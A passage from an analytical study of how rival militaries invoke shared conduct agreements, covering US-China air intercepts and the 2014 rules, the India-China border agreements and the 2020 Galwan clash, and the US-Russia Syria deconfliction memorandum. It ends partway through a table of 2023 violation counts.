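Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, reported that intercepts had remained frequent since 2001 but that Chinese pilots carried them out much more safely. He is a retired US Navy captain and a critic of Beijing's position, so the concession carries some weight. The talks may have helped, but Wang's death and the crisis that followed gave China ample reason to restrain its pilots anyway. The problem had also been fairly local. The Pentagon said in 2001 that the aggressive intercepts took place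 south of China and not to the east, which suggested that the navy unit on Hainan was responsible. Beijing could correct that unit's habits without conceding anything on the larger question.

China continued to put pressure on American ships by other means. In March 2009, three Chinese government vessels and two cargo ships surrounded USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it to make an emergency stop. Pedrozo considers this part of a shift in which China turned from its navy to civilian agencies, and then to commercial ships and fishing boats acting for the government.

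### What the 2014 rules added

On 19 August 2014 a Chinese J-11 fighter intercepted an American P-8 patrol aircraft east of Hainan. The Pentagon said the fighter brought its wingtip within 20 feet of the P-8 and then rolled over it, passing within 45 feet. Dutton (2015), in *MOUs*, says the incident pushed the US government to get results before that November's summit in Beijing. The countries' defence ministries signed two memoranda in early November. One covers advance notice of major military activities, and the other, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), covers encounters at sea and in the air.

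China had long refused an agreement on encounters because such an agreement implied the kind of hostility that had existed between Washington and Moscow. According to a press account that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command republished, both governments had accepted that they could not reconcile their readings of maritime law and that they could not let an accident derail the relationship.

In The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014), the maritime policy analyst Mark Valencia pointed out that the rules for ships essentially repeat rules both countries had already accepted in the international collision regulations and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of signals and procedures that Pacific navies had adopted that April. The negotiators ran out of time for rules between aircraft, which were the most urgent part, and added them in September 2015 through the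 *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior (Supplement)* (2015). Under the air rules, pilots should keep a secure distance and communicate clearly. Aircrew should also avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", the Macau Daily Times reported.

The United States and China have little room to dispute where the rules apply. Bonnie Glaser, an Asia specialist at a Washington think tank, told NDTV in 2015 that the rules applied wherever the two countries' naval and air forces might meet, but that an aggressive operator could still ignore them.

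The memorandum also gives the two sides something definite to discuss at their annual meeting, where they now assess the past year's encounters against the rules. But *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, an American commentary on the memorandum, notes that neither text has an enforcement process. The rules are "not intended to be binding under international law", and either side can discontinue them. They are also "without prejudice" to each side's policy on military activity in China's exclusive economic zone, so neither government gave up its position by signing.

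### The intercepts of 2021 to 2023

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Releases Declassified Images, Videos of Coercive and Risky PLA Operational Behavior* (October 2023) presents images and videos of 15 encounters over the East and South China Seas with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The closest was on 24 May 2022, when a Chinese fighter came within 15 feet to the side of an American aircraft and 10 feet below it. On 21 December 2022 another flew within 20 feet of an American plane's nose, forcing the crew to take evasive action. In August 2023 a fighter did a barrel roll around an American aircraft.

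Ely Ratner, the assistant secretary of defence responsible for the region, told reporters that there had been more than 180 "coercive and risky" incidents involving American aircraft since autumn 2021, and nearly 300 including those involving allies and partners (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, *Sabrina Singh, Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary, Holds a Press Briefing*, 2023). He added that the two-year total was higher than the total for the previous decade. That is about 90 a year, compared with an earlier average of no more than about 18.

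The increase is probably real, but the figures are hard to interpret. Reporters at the briefing noticed that the Pentagon had replaced its usual phrase, "unsafe and unprofessional", with "coercive and risky". Admiral John Aquilino, then the American commander in the region, said that only a subset of the 180 met the older description, and officials would not say how many. Part of the data is classified. The Pentagon gave no total for American flights or for safe intercepts, so the share that went badly is unknown.

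In the release, the Pentagon accused China of trying to intimidate other countries into giving up their rights under international law. It never cited the 2014 memorandum, even though one case matched its rules almost word for word. On 23 June 2022, an American operator radioed a Chinese fighter that had come within 40 feet, and its pilot answered with an expletive. The Pentagon may have preferred general international law because it binds China, or because the press and allied governments had never heard of the memorandum. Either way, the Pentagon was making a public appeal and left the specific promises for the confidential meetings, which China had by then suspended.

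### Why a shared text does not settle the quarrel

Both governments rely on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China is a party to it, and the United States accepts much of it as customary law. China argues that surveillance in its exclusive economic zone is a hostile act that violates the Convention's clauses on peaceful purposes. The United States answers that a coastal state's rights in the zone concern resources, and that other states keep their high-seas freedoms there, including the freedom to gather intelligence. Pedrozo defends this position at length. The Convention restricts intelligence gathering only for ships passing through the territorial sea, within 12 nautical miles of the coast.

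This is reciprocal reference, but neither side's citation answers the other's complaint, because rules about how to behave in an encounter can't determine whether it should happen. Suppose a Chinese pilot keeps a safe distance throughout an intercept. Washington then has nothing to object to, but Beijing still objects to the American plane being there. If the plane stayed away, Beijing would be satisfied, but Washington would have given up a freedom it considers its right.

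Safe intercepts may even work against Chinese policy. The Pentagon concluded in 2023 that China was trying to pressure the United States and others into reducing lawful operations near areas that Beijing claims. The Pentagon is not a neutral judge, but its conclusion fits what Chinese leaders have asked for. Jiang demanded an end to the flights in 2001, and in 2014 General Fan Changlong, a vice chairman of China's Central Military Commission, called on the United States to halt its "close-in" surveillance. If China uses danger to discourage the flights, reminding it that an intercept was dangerous mostly confirms that the United States noticed the danger.

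The game in the first section gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Each side gained 3 a round if both complied, and the agreement held if states gave the next round a weight of at least 0.5. Suppose mutual compliance is worth only 2 to China, because the flights continue undisturbed. If the other numbers stay the same, the minimum weight for China rises to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75, so the same American threat to abandon the rules would restrain China only if it gave much more weight to the future.

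### The suspension of 2022 and the return to talks

China suspended the meetings in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, not over any breach of the 1998 agreement or the 2014 rules. In 1980, by contrast, the US Navy went ahead with its review in Moscow within months of the invasion of Afghanistan. The US–China meetings resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which draws on the South China Morning Post.

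By the Pentagon's count, the rise in intercepts began almost a year before the suspension. Five of the 15 published cases, including the closest intercept, happened before the suspension. The other ten happened between December 2022 and September 2023, when there were no meetings. These cases can't show a trend, because the Pentagon chose which ones to publish. ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion* describes a near miss at sea during the suspension, when a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one on 3 June 2023.

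The evidence for the period since April 2024 is thinner, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published a comparable count. After the November 2025 meeting, China's navy said both sides agreed that the talks had helped their forces interact more safely (CGTN, 2025), but this is one participant's account and includes no figures. Even a clear fall in intercepts would be hard to attribute to the meetings, because relations were already improving when the naval talks resumed. In November 2023, the two governments had agreed to reopen a military hotline that Beijing had also suspended over Pelosi's visit. The same political decision could have brought back the meetings and restrained the pilots.

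### The meetings of 2026

A working group under the 1998 agreement met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in Beijing. In a statement on the meeting, the Chinese military said that the two sides had assessed how they were carrying out the 2014 rules (Anadolu, 2026). It also opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment" and accused unnamed parties of using freedom of navigation as a pretext. The military thus endorsed the rules while repeating its old objection to the flights.

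The two leaders met again in Washington in September. China's foreign ministry then announced that the countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026); the same package included a separate channel for AI incidents. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says they considered additional channels and ways to exchange information promptly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

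The annual meeting and the year's second working group took place in Shanghai later in November, the same week that Xi and Trump met again, this time in Shenzhen. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the delegations reviewed the year's encounters under the 2014 rules and agreed on topics for 2027. Senior commanders have also started talking. Aquilino said in 2023 that he had spent two and a half years asking to speak to his Chinese counterparts, without success. In August 2026 his successor, Admiral Samuel Paparo, met in Canada with the head of China's Eastern Theatre Command.

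The planned memorandum could make it easier to reach someone after a collision. In 2001, American officials struggled for days to get answers about the EP-3's crew. But a crisis channel works only if both sides answer it. Beijing cut off the existing hotline in 2022, and contact through it has been limited even since the two governments agreed to reopen it.

### The case against a treaty, and the reply

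Some officers and academics have argued for a binding incidents-at-sea treaty with China, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement. Pedrozo, who worked at the Pentagon while it negotiated the 1998 agreement, made the fullest case against one. He accepts that the US–Soviet agreement worked, and repeats an estimate that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. But he thinks it worked because both navies wanted to move freely around the world. China wants American flights near its territory to stop. He expected it to use treaty negotiations to demand a minimum distance, and then to push for fewer and fewer flights.

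The 2014 memorandum is a fair test of that fear. The United States obtained rules without giving up its legal position, and it kept flying. But it managed this by accepting a non-binding text that left out the central dispute. Treaty negotiators would have to settle that dispute or leave it out again.

Pedrozo also objected that a treaty between navies would not cover most of the offenders, because civilian agencies carried out the great majority of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. This was a strong argument after the Impeccable incident. It explains much less about 2021 to 2023, when the Pentagon complained about intercepts by military pilots, whom the 2014 rules already covered.

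His argument about status has held up less well. In 2012 the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none in service, and he did not want a treaty to raise the Chinese navy's standing or help it win a larger budget. China has since put carriers into service without any such treaty. Valencia's article in The Diplomat called the worry about treating China as an equal "arrogant and short-sighted".

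Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the US Navy, gave the simpler reason in 2011 that the collision regulations were already enough. They bind both countries, but they are rules for ships and don't cover how closely a fighter pilot may approach a patrol aircraft. Pedrozo's complaint that China breaks its promises is harder to answer. He cites research voyages in Japan's zone without the notice required by a 2001 agreement, and the use of force against Vietnamese fishing boats after a 2002 declaration of restraint. A binding treaty would entitle the United States to suspend the rules after a material breach, but those rules protect its own aircrews, who fly close to China far more often than Chinese crews fly close to the United States.

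Valencia proposed voluntary guidelines on which military and intelligence activities are acceptable in another country's exclusive economic zone. These would at least address Beijing's complaint. He acknowledged the US military would resist, since it has better technology and sees no reason to limit its use. China also gathers intelligence in the American and Japanese zones, so it has some interest in preserving the freedom to do so, even though it objects to others doing the same in its own zone. Pedrozo thought China might change its position as its navy ranged further from home, as Moscow did on innocent passage in 1989. The Chinese military's statement after the Hawaii meeting contains no sign of such a change.

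## The India–China border agreements and the Galwan clash of 2020

China has also signed agreements with India about how their forces should behave when they meet on land, along the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border. The two governments have never jointly marked the line, and they disagree about where it runs and how long it is. Two patrols can therefore meet and each be on its own side according to its own government, whereas American and Chinese officers who argue about an intercept can usually agree on where the aircraft were relative to the coast. In the east, the line passes Sikkim and Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. In the west, where both armies keep the most troops, it separates Ladakh from Aksai Chin, which China controls and India claims.

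### Four agreements about an unmarked line

India and China signed the *Agreement on the Maintenance of Peace and Tranquility* (1993) without settling where the boundary should be. Each side promised to respect the Line of Actual Control in the meantime and to keep its forces near the line to a "minimum level" compatible with good relations. Soldiers who cross the line must go back as soon as the other side cautions them. The agreement left the troop ceilings and the methods of verification to later talks.

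The 1996 agreement on military confidence-building measures added the rule on gunfire. Article 6, as quoted in The Business Standard's *‘No restrictions on using firearms’*, forbids both sides to open fire, conduct blasting or "hunt with guns or explosives" within two kilometres of the line, though soldiers may still carry guns. The mention of hunting and blasting suggests the drafters were worried about accidents as well as combat. Delhi Policy Group's *Stabilising the Line of Actual Control* notes that Article 10 called for an exchange of maps showing where each side thought the line ran. The maps could have shown both armies which stretches were in dispute.

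Under a 2005 protocol, both groups of soldiers in a face-off must stop, return to their bases at the same time and then report to their headquarters. Neither may use or threaten force, or put up marks or signs on the spot. The *Border Defence Cooperation* agreement of 2013 bans following the other side's patrols in areas where the two governments still had "no common understanding" of the line. In those areas, it also requires both forces to exercise "maximum self-restraint" and prevent any exchange of fire.

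These texts look binding, unlike the US–China memorandum of 2014. They are worded as obligations, and the 2013 agreement provides for termination only with both sides' consent.

India's defence minister, Arun Jaitley, told parliament that Chinese troops had violated Article 6 of the 2013 agreement by tailing an Indian patrol in eastern Ladakh on 2 June 2014. India's Ministry of Defence recorded that the army protested on 15 July at a flag meeting, a meeting of local commanders. The complaint was precise and went through a military channel, but it came six weeks after the incident. Jaitley knew of no other violation of Article 6 since the agreement was signed. Delhi Policy Group nevertheless describes a steady erosion of the confidence-building measures from 2013 onwards.

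### The night of 15 June 2020

Tension rose in Ladakh in the spring of 2020. China says Indian troops had been building roads and bridges at and across the line in the Galwan Valley since April, and crossed it at night on 6 May. India says Chinese troops began obstructing its usual patrols in the valley in early May and tried to cross the line elsewhere in the middle of the month. Soldiers from the two sides brawled at Pangong Tso, a lake to the south, on 5 and 6 May. Senior commanders met on 6 June and agreed on steps to separate their forces.

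Nine days later, soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley for seven hours without firing a gun. The fighting killed 20 Indian soldiers, including the commanding officer of the 16 Bihar battalion. They were the first Indian soldiers killed in a clash with Chinese troops since 1975. Liu's *Why are Indian and Chinese soldiers fighting* reported that 76 more were injured and that the two sides fought with their bare hands, sticks and rocks. An Indian officer told The Business Standard that Chinese troops had used iron rods and clubs studded with nails in the clashes that summer. According to ThePrint's *India changes rules of engagement at LAC after Galwan Valley clash*, Chinese forces also captured ten Indian soldiers and released them three days later. China gave no figure for its casualties at the time.

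### Two accounts of one telephone call

In its first public statement, on 16 June, India blamed China for departing from the commanders' consensus and said both sides could have avoided casualties if China had "scrupulously followed" it. The Indian Embassy in Sweden published the text as *Official Spokesperson's response to media queries* (2020). The foreign ministers, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar and Wang Yi, spoke by telephone the next day. India's Ministry of External Affairs published an account of the call in *Phone call between External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar and Foreign Minister* (2020), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *State Councilor and Foreign Minister Wang Yi Speaks* (2020).

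| | India's account | China's account |
|---|---|---|
| What started it | China tried to put up a structure on India's side of the line | Indian troops crossed the line again and made deliberate provocations |
| Who caused the violence | China, by "pre-meditated and planned action" | India, by attacking Chinese soldiers who had come to negotiate |
| The 6 June understanding | The commanders agreed to disengage, and both sides should now carry that out | Indian troops "openly broke" the commanders' consensus |
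| The older agreements | China violated "all our agreements" against changing the status quo | India "seriously violated agreements on border issues" |
| What the other side should do | Reassess its actions and take corrective steps | Investigate, punish those responsible and discipline its troops |
| What the ministers agreed | Carry out the 6 June understanding and keep the peace under the bilateral agreements | Observe the 6 June consensus and keep the peace under the existing agreements |

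This is an almost pure case of reciprocal reference, because each government accused the other of breaking the same understanding, reached eleven days earlier, and the same older agreements. In these accounts, neither government named any of the older agreements by year or article, so a reader can't tell which promise each thought the other had broken.

Both governments became more specific over the following week. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on June 24, 2020*, China said India had promised on 6 June not to patrol or build beyond the mouth of the Galwan river, and that each side was to have an observation post on its own side of the river mouth. China said India had then demanded that it dismantle its post and, on the night of the clash, had torn down Chinese tents. In an earlier statement, published by the Indian Embassy in Berlin (2020), India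 had rejected what it called China's misrepresentation of the understanding. It also called China's claims about where the line ran in the valley "exaggerated and untenable" and inconsistent with China's own past position. The two governments therefore disagreed about what had been promised as well as who had broken the promise.

On 25 June India finally cited a particular clause. The Indian Embassy in Dublin's *Portion of the Transcript on the India-China Border Issue* (2020) quotes the 1993 rule that each side keep its forces to a minimum level. India accused China of breaking this rule by massing troops and weapons since early May, but also acknowledged sending large forces of its own in response. The two governments had not agreed on a ceiling, so neither could show what number of troops would break the rule.

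The exchange helped keep the two sides talking. Both accounts of the call ended with a promise to carry out the 6 June understanding, and the commanders met again on 22 and 23 June. But India said on 25 June that both armies were still in the area in large numbers.

### Why armed soldiers did not shoot

Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party, asked whether the government had sent soldiers to Galwan unarmed. Jaishankar answered on Twitter that all troops on border duty carried arms, including those at Galwan. He wrote that the soldiers at Galwan had not fired because of a "long-standing practice (as per 1996 & 2005 agreements)" of not using firearms in face-offs.

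The answer was politically convenient, since it put the blame for a terrible outcome on a promise that earlier governments had made. But it fits Indian officers' account of their routine, in which forward troops slung their guns on their backs and kept the magazines in pouches. Deccan Chronicle's *Army gets free hand to open fire at LAC* attributes the practice of patrolling with unloaded guns to the 1996 agreement. In Global Times' *India Lifting Arms Rules at Border Endangers Its Own Security* (2020), Lin Minwang, a Chinese scholar at Fudan University, similarly attributes the absence of firearms to the border agreements. However, the Global Times article misquotes the 1996 rule by replacing "hunt" with "patrol", which would make every armed patrol near the line a violation.

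Indian veterans disagreed about whether the ban on opening fire applied to soldiers fighting for their lives. Lieutenant General B. S. Jaswal, a former head of India's Northern Command, argued that soldiers who may carry weapons must be allowed to use them in an attack like the one at Galwan. Other retired commanders said that the clash was not an ordinary face-off. The 2005 and 2013 texts make Jaswal's reading harder to defend, because they forbid any use of force in a face-off, whether with clubs or guns.

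### New orders, and the shots of September

Within days of the clash, Indian officers told reporters that commanders now had "complete freedom of action" and could use firearms in extraordinary situations. ThePrint reported that India had told China about the change through diplomatic and military channels. This was a threat of the kind described in the first section, because China now knew that Indian troops might respond to another attack with gunfire. Lin replied that if India opened fire, China would not hesitate either.

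India did not suspend the 1996 agreement. Ending it would have automatically ended the 2005 protocol too. In December 2020 India's foreign ministry was still calling on both sides to observe the 1993 and 1996 agreements "in their entirety", according to Scroll.in.

The new freedom was also narrower than the press reports suggested. On 31 August, hours after Indian troops had seized heights south of Pangong Tso, four Chinese tanks with infantry advanced towards them. The Caravan's *Naravane's Moment of Truth* (2026) describes the encounter, drawing on the unpublished memoir of General Manoj Naravane, then India's army chief. Indian soldiers fired an illuminating round as a warning, but the tanks kept coming. Naravane had orders not to open fire "till cleared from the very top" and spent the evening telephoning ministers for instructions. ThePrint's *Why Rahul Gandhi wasn’t allowed to read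 an excerpt*, by a Congress party member, adds that a detachment in physical danger could fire in self-defence as a last resort. Naravane was eventually told to do what he thought appropriate. He refused a request to use artillery and moved Indian tanks up to the pass, and the Chinese tanks withdrew.

Troops fired shots on 7 September, and each side blamed the other. China's military said that Indian troops had crossed the line near the lake and fired warning shots at a Chinese patrol that was about to negotiate. Its spokesman called this a serious violation of "related agreements" (Caixin Global, *China accuses Indian troops of outrageously firing warning shots*, 2020). India replied that Chinese troops had approached an Indian position and fired a few rounds into the air when the Indians turned them back. It accused China of "blatantly violating agreements" (Indian Embassy in Cairo, *Situation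 in Eastern Ladakh*, 2020).

Neither government claimed a right to fire. India had announced less than three months earlier that its commanders could use their guns, so it could have defended warning shots, but it denied firing any. Both governments evidently still thought that opening fire would put them in the wrong, which is better evidence that the rule mattered than either side's accusations. The incident also shows that a clear rule may not settle who broke it, since everyone knew that shots had been fired but outsiders could not tell which side had fired them.

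### From the Moscow statement to 2026

The foreign ministers met in Moscow on 10 September and issued a joint statement reaffirming the existing agreements. China's first press note on Wang's remarks left out the usual accusations, but its ambassador in India soon repeated them (The Wire, *Chinese Ambassador Reiterates Charge of Indian 'Provocations' at LAC*).

India and China took far longer to separate their forces than to reaffirm the rules. They partially withdrew at Pangong Tso in February 2021, but the standoff in Ladakh lasted until the two governments reached an understanding in October 2024, which Vision IAS's *India and China reach agreement on patrolling arrangements* (2024) describes as an arrangement for patrols along the line. Even after the armies had disengaged at some points, 50,000 to 60,000 troops remained, according to RNA Media's *Elephant-Dragon Tango*.

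In the summer of 2026, tensions shifted to the eastern sector of the border. *Mix of factors prompt India-China military talks in eastern sector* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) reported that in July residents of Taksing, a remote village in Arunachal Pradesh, saw Chinese soldiers or their markings in an undemarcated area where both armies had patrolled before. *India, China armies hold LAC talks in Arunachal Pradesh* (Hindustan Times) described several face-offs that grew more serious towards the end of the month.

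This time the channels worked quickly. On 25 August the two governments' special representatives agreed in Beijing on eight points, including new meeting places for senior commanders. The Sentinel's *India, China Hold Corps Commander-Level Dialogue in Arunachal Pradesh* (2026) reports that senior commanders held their first meeting in the eastern sector on 6 and 7 September, first on the Indian side and then on the Chinese side. On 22 November Bhattacharjya reported that the talks had finished for the time being. One source said de-escalation was visible, but an analyst said India still had heavy forces in the area. Xi Jinping's visit to New Delhi in September gave both governments another reason to ease tensions.

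The special representatives also agreed to seek an "early and substantial harvest" on fixing the boundary. ETV Bharat's *India-China Boundary Talks* (2026) points out that this does not commit them to any particular line or sector, and that the expert groups must first agree on their terms of reference.

### Did the rule restrain anyone?

The best argument against giving the 1996 rule much credit is that the gunfire had stopped 21 years before the rule existed. In September 2020 China's foreign ministry called the shots near the lake the first gunfire on the border since 1975, according to The Wire's *China lodges solemn representation with India over claim of Army troops firing*. Both countries have nuclear weapons and fought a war in 1962, so each had good reason to fear that a shot might lead to another war. Naravane's orders on 31 August fit this explanation, since a government afraid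 of starting a war would require clearance from the very top.

Fear of escalation explains the behaviour of governments better than that of the soldiers at Galwan. A soldier losing a fight to opponents with clubs has an urgent reason to shoot and is unlikely to be thinking about nuclear strategy. Training and unloaded guns probably did more to prevent shooting, and Indian reports attribute both to the agreements. The rule may have helped mainly by turning a general fear of war into a habit that soldiers kept to even in a fight at night. The evidence is mostly Indian, though, and includes little about how Chinese troops carried their weapons.

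The ban may also have changed the form of the violence more than the amount. The Sunday Guardian, taking India's side, argues that China exploited Indian restraint by using other weapons. Soldiers who bring nail-studded clubs to a confrontation have prepared to hurt people without shooting them. Twenty Indian soldiers and an unconfirmed number of Chinese troops still died, but a gunfight between forces of that size could have killed many more people and been harder to stop.

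The rule on gunfire held at Galwan while the rules on troop numbers and on respecting the line failed, partly because soldiers can obey the gunfire rule without knowing where the line is. Suppose the Indian and Chinese versions of the line are 800 metres apart and two patrols meet between them. Both are within two kilometres of either version, so the ban on opening fire applies whoever is right. But each patrol thinks the other has crossed the line, so each may caution the other to go back under the 1993 agreement, and each may refuse in good faith. A shot is also a single, audible event, while a build-up happens gradually and the agreement sets no number at which it becomes a breach.

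Clarity can't be the whole explanation, because the 2005 procedure for face-offs is also clear. Anyone can see whether both groups have stopped and gone back to base, and neither group needs to know where the line runs in order to comply. The procedure still failed at Galwan, probably because following it could mean giving up land. If one side believed the other had just built something on its territory, withdrawing would leave the structure in place, whereas holding fire conceded no territory.

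Since 2020 the two armies have tried another way to deal with the unmarked line, creating buffer zones in parts of Galwan, Hot Springs and Pangong Tso. If both armies have to keep out of a zone, a patrol inside it breaks the rule whichever version of the line is correct. The Congress party member writing in ThePrint complains that these zones lie mostly on land India claims and keep Indian troops from places they used to reach freely.

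## US and Russian complaints under the Syria flight-safety memorandum

The United States and Russia each accused the other of dozens or hundreds of violations of their 2015 memorandum on flight safety over Syria. They did not publish its text, whereas the border agreements that India and China accused each other of breaking are public.

### Two air wars over one country

Russia began bombing in Syria at the end of September 2015, about a year after a US-led coalition started attacking the Islamic State group there. Russia intervened to save President Bashar al-Assad, and most of its early strikes hit his other opponents, some of whom had American support. *Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng, 2019), a history of the arrangement based partly on interviews with US officials, describes how a Russian general walked into the US defence attaché's office in Baghdad and demanded that American aircraft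 stop flying over Syria.

The flights continued, and on 20 October the two sides signed a memorandum. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria*, the memorandum instructed aircrews to fly professionally and gave them radio frequencies for talking to each other. It also set up a line of communication on the ground and a working group for any problems. The two sides did not agree to share intelligence or targets. Congress had banned military cooperation with Russia, and American officials called the work "deconfliction", meaning the two forces kept out of each other's way without helping each other.

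The Pentagon's spokesman, Peter Cook, said the Russians had asked for the terms to stay private. Inside Defense's *US, Russia sign Syrian airspace agreement* reported that the memorandum covered drones as well as crewed aircraft and called for a "safe distance". When reporters pressed Cook to define that distance, he said that "anything that could be deemed as threatening or hostile" could be a violation. Outsiders therefore didn't know how close aircraft could fly to each other without violating the memorandum, or whether it was legally binding.

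The crisis channel connected the US air operations centre in Qatar with Russian officers at Khmeimim air base in western Syria, day and night. The effect of a call depended on the other side's intentions. In June 2016 Russian aircraft bombed al-Tanf, a garrison near the Jordanian and Iraqi borders that the coalition used. US officers telephoned to stop the attack, but Russian planes struck again ninety minutes later. That September, American aircraft aiming at Islamic State mistakenly killed dozens of Syrian government soldiers. Russian officers telephoned, and the Americans stopped at once. The Americans had learned something new from the call, whereas the Russians returned to al-Tanf after already hearing the US objection.

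### The suspensions of 2017

On 7 April 2017 the United States fired missiles at Shayrat, a Syrian air base it linked to chemical weapons. The same day, Russia's defence ministry summoned an American attaché and sent Washington a note suspending the memorandum from 8 April, according to *Russian MoD Suspends Deconfliction Channel With US on Syria Flights* (2017). Moscow objected to the strike itself, which it called aggression against a sovereign state, rather than to a breach of the flight-safety rules. Weiss and Ng report that the United States had even used the memorandum's channel to manage the risk of the strike. China similarly suspended naval talks in 2022 to protest something outside the agreement behind them.

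On the day of the announcement, Bodner (2017) judged in *Why Russia Tore Up the Syria Airspace Safety Agreement* that it would change little in Syria. US officers were certainly using the line by mid-May, when they asked the Russians for help after a column of Syrian government vehicles entered the agreed security zone around al-Tanf. The column ignored warnings and the coalition bombed it.

Russia's second suspension did involve a complaint about how the Americans had used the arrangement. On 18 June pro-government forces attacked a town held by the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a US-backed, Kurdish-led militia. The coalition telephoned the Russians to calm the situation, but the attack went on. A few hours later a Syrian Su-22 dropped bombs near SDF fighters, and an American F-18 shot it down. Russia said the Pentagon had failed to use the hotline before shooting down the plane. It announced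 that it would suspend the memorandum and track and target coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates.

Both accounts of how the telephone line was used could be true, since a call about a ground attack is different from a warning that a particular jet is about to be shot down. The call records that could resolve the question are not public.

The line seems to have kept working. General Joseph Dunford, the top US military officer, said on 19 June that the two sides had used it "over the last few hours", according to RFE/RL. On 23 June a coalition spokesman, Colonel Ryan Dillon, said it was open and in use. The Washington Examiner's *US says it's still talking to Russia over the Syria deconfliction hotline* (2017) also reported that Dillon strongly implied the Russians had used it to announce six cruise missiles they were firing into Syria from the Mediterranean. Weiss and Ng conclude that nobody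 ever shut the line down, despite several announced suspensions. Most of this testimony is American, but Russia had good reason to keep the line because it needed it for its own pilots' safety. Russia also seldom acted on its threat to target coalition aircraft, since its air-defence crews rarely locked their radars onto other countries' jets.

That summer the two militaries agreed on a dividing line that broadly followed the Euphrates, and in November they extended it and agreed to give notice before crossing. It is easier to check whether an aircraft has crossed a river than whether it has kept a "safe distance", but the coalition reported late in 2017 that Russian and Syrian aircraft were still flying east of the line six to eight times a day, about a tenth of all flights.

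### Khasham and the force that Russia disowned

On the night of 7 February 2018, between 300 and 500 fighters with tanks and artillery attacked an outpost near Khasham, in eastern Syria, where American special forces were stationed with the SDF. The Americans had watched the force gather for a week. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, said that well before the attack, the Americans had reminded Russian officers over the telephone line that coalition troops were there.

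US officers repeated the warnings as the attack developed. The Russian officers replied that they had no connection with the Russian-speaking fighters in the force, and further calls during the battle did not stop the attack. The Americans then destroyed much of the attacking force with aircraft and artillery. *Pentagon plays down Russian influence in Syria after clash with US-backed forces* (Detsch, 2018) gives the Pentagon's estimate of about 100 attackers killed. The Russians among them reportedly belonged to Wagner, a private military company that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin controlled.

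The Americans could accuse Russia of breaking its promises only if Russia was responsible for the men. When the Russian officers disowned them, the dispute shifted from what the men had done to whether Russia was responsible for them, which the Americans could not establish over the telephone in the middle of a battle. Russia's responsibility remained hard to establish afterwards. US intelligence reportedly intercepted messages in which Prigozhin said an unnamed Russian minister had approved the attack. But Prigozhin was also quarrelling with the defence ministry over contracts, so the Russian officers at Khmeimim may have been telling the truth, or may have been happy to let Wagner run the risk.

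Washington did not press the accusation. The US defence secretary, James Mattis, said the next day, "I think the Russians would've told us" (quoted in The War Zone's *Russian Mercenaries Take The Lead In Attacks On US And Allied Forces*). Lake (2018), in *Don't Be Fooled*, objected that Mattis was giving Vladimir Putin "plausible deniability". Hanlon (2018), in *Response to Russian Proxies Undermines Deterrence in Middle East and Eastern Europe*, argued that the Kremlin used forces like Wagner to avoid being held accountable, and that the American response let it succeed.

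These criticisms of the accusation are fair, but by denying that the men were Russian forces, Moscow also made it harder for itself to protest when the Americans killed them. Its foreign ministry disputed the death toll and said "the issue is not about Russian servicemen", according to Code and Dagger. The denial probably also made it easier for US commanders to decide to open fire, because they could tell themselves they weren't attacking the Russian army. A state that disowns hackers risks much less, since their victims can rarely strike back immediately.

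The battle did not damage the channel. General Joseph Votel, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, later told lawmakers that nothing about the channel had changed and that the discussions remained "very professional".

### The rival counts of 2023

By 2023, Russian officials were accusing the coalition of violating protocols of 9 December 2019 as well as the original memorandum. Like the memorandum, the protocols were unpublished, but a US Air Force spokeswoman gave some idea of the rules when she explained her own figures to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two sides had agreed to notify each other before flying through certain areas and to keep set distances from each other's aircraft and ground troops. She also counted armed flights over ground troops as violations.

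The arrangement was already under strain. In September 2022 Russia reportedly began to use the hotline only intermittently, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. That November a Russian surface-to-air missile missed an American MQ-9 drone over Syria. In March 2023 a Russian jet collided with another MQ-9 over the Black Sea, and US Air Forces Central recorded repeated Russian flights over American positions in Syria. It publicly expressed alarm on 19 April and later released footage of a Russian fighter in coalition airspace.

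The Russian figures came from Rear Admiral Oleg Gurinov, deputy head of the defence ministry's "reconciliation" centre in Syria. He accused the coalition of "deliberate and systematic" violations, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (2023). This is the plainest reciprocal reference of the cases so far, because each side counted the other's breaches of the same documents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russia Continues Dangerous Flights in Syria, Risking ‘International Incident’* gives the later American figures. Some of the Russian figures appear in TASS's *US-led coalition drones reportedly violate flight safety rules in Syria 12 times* (2023), Sputnik's *Russian Military Says US-Led Coalition Breached Deconfliction Protocols 12 Times in Syria* (2023) and a later Sputnik report (2023).

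| Who counted | Period in 2023 | Count | What was in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 March to 19 April | 63 | Flights without the agreed notice, flights inside agreed distances, armed flights over troops |
| United States | 1 March to 28 April | 85 | Violations of airspace assigned to the US; officials also gave a figure of 26 armed overflights |
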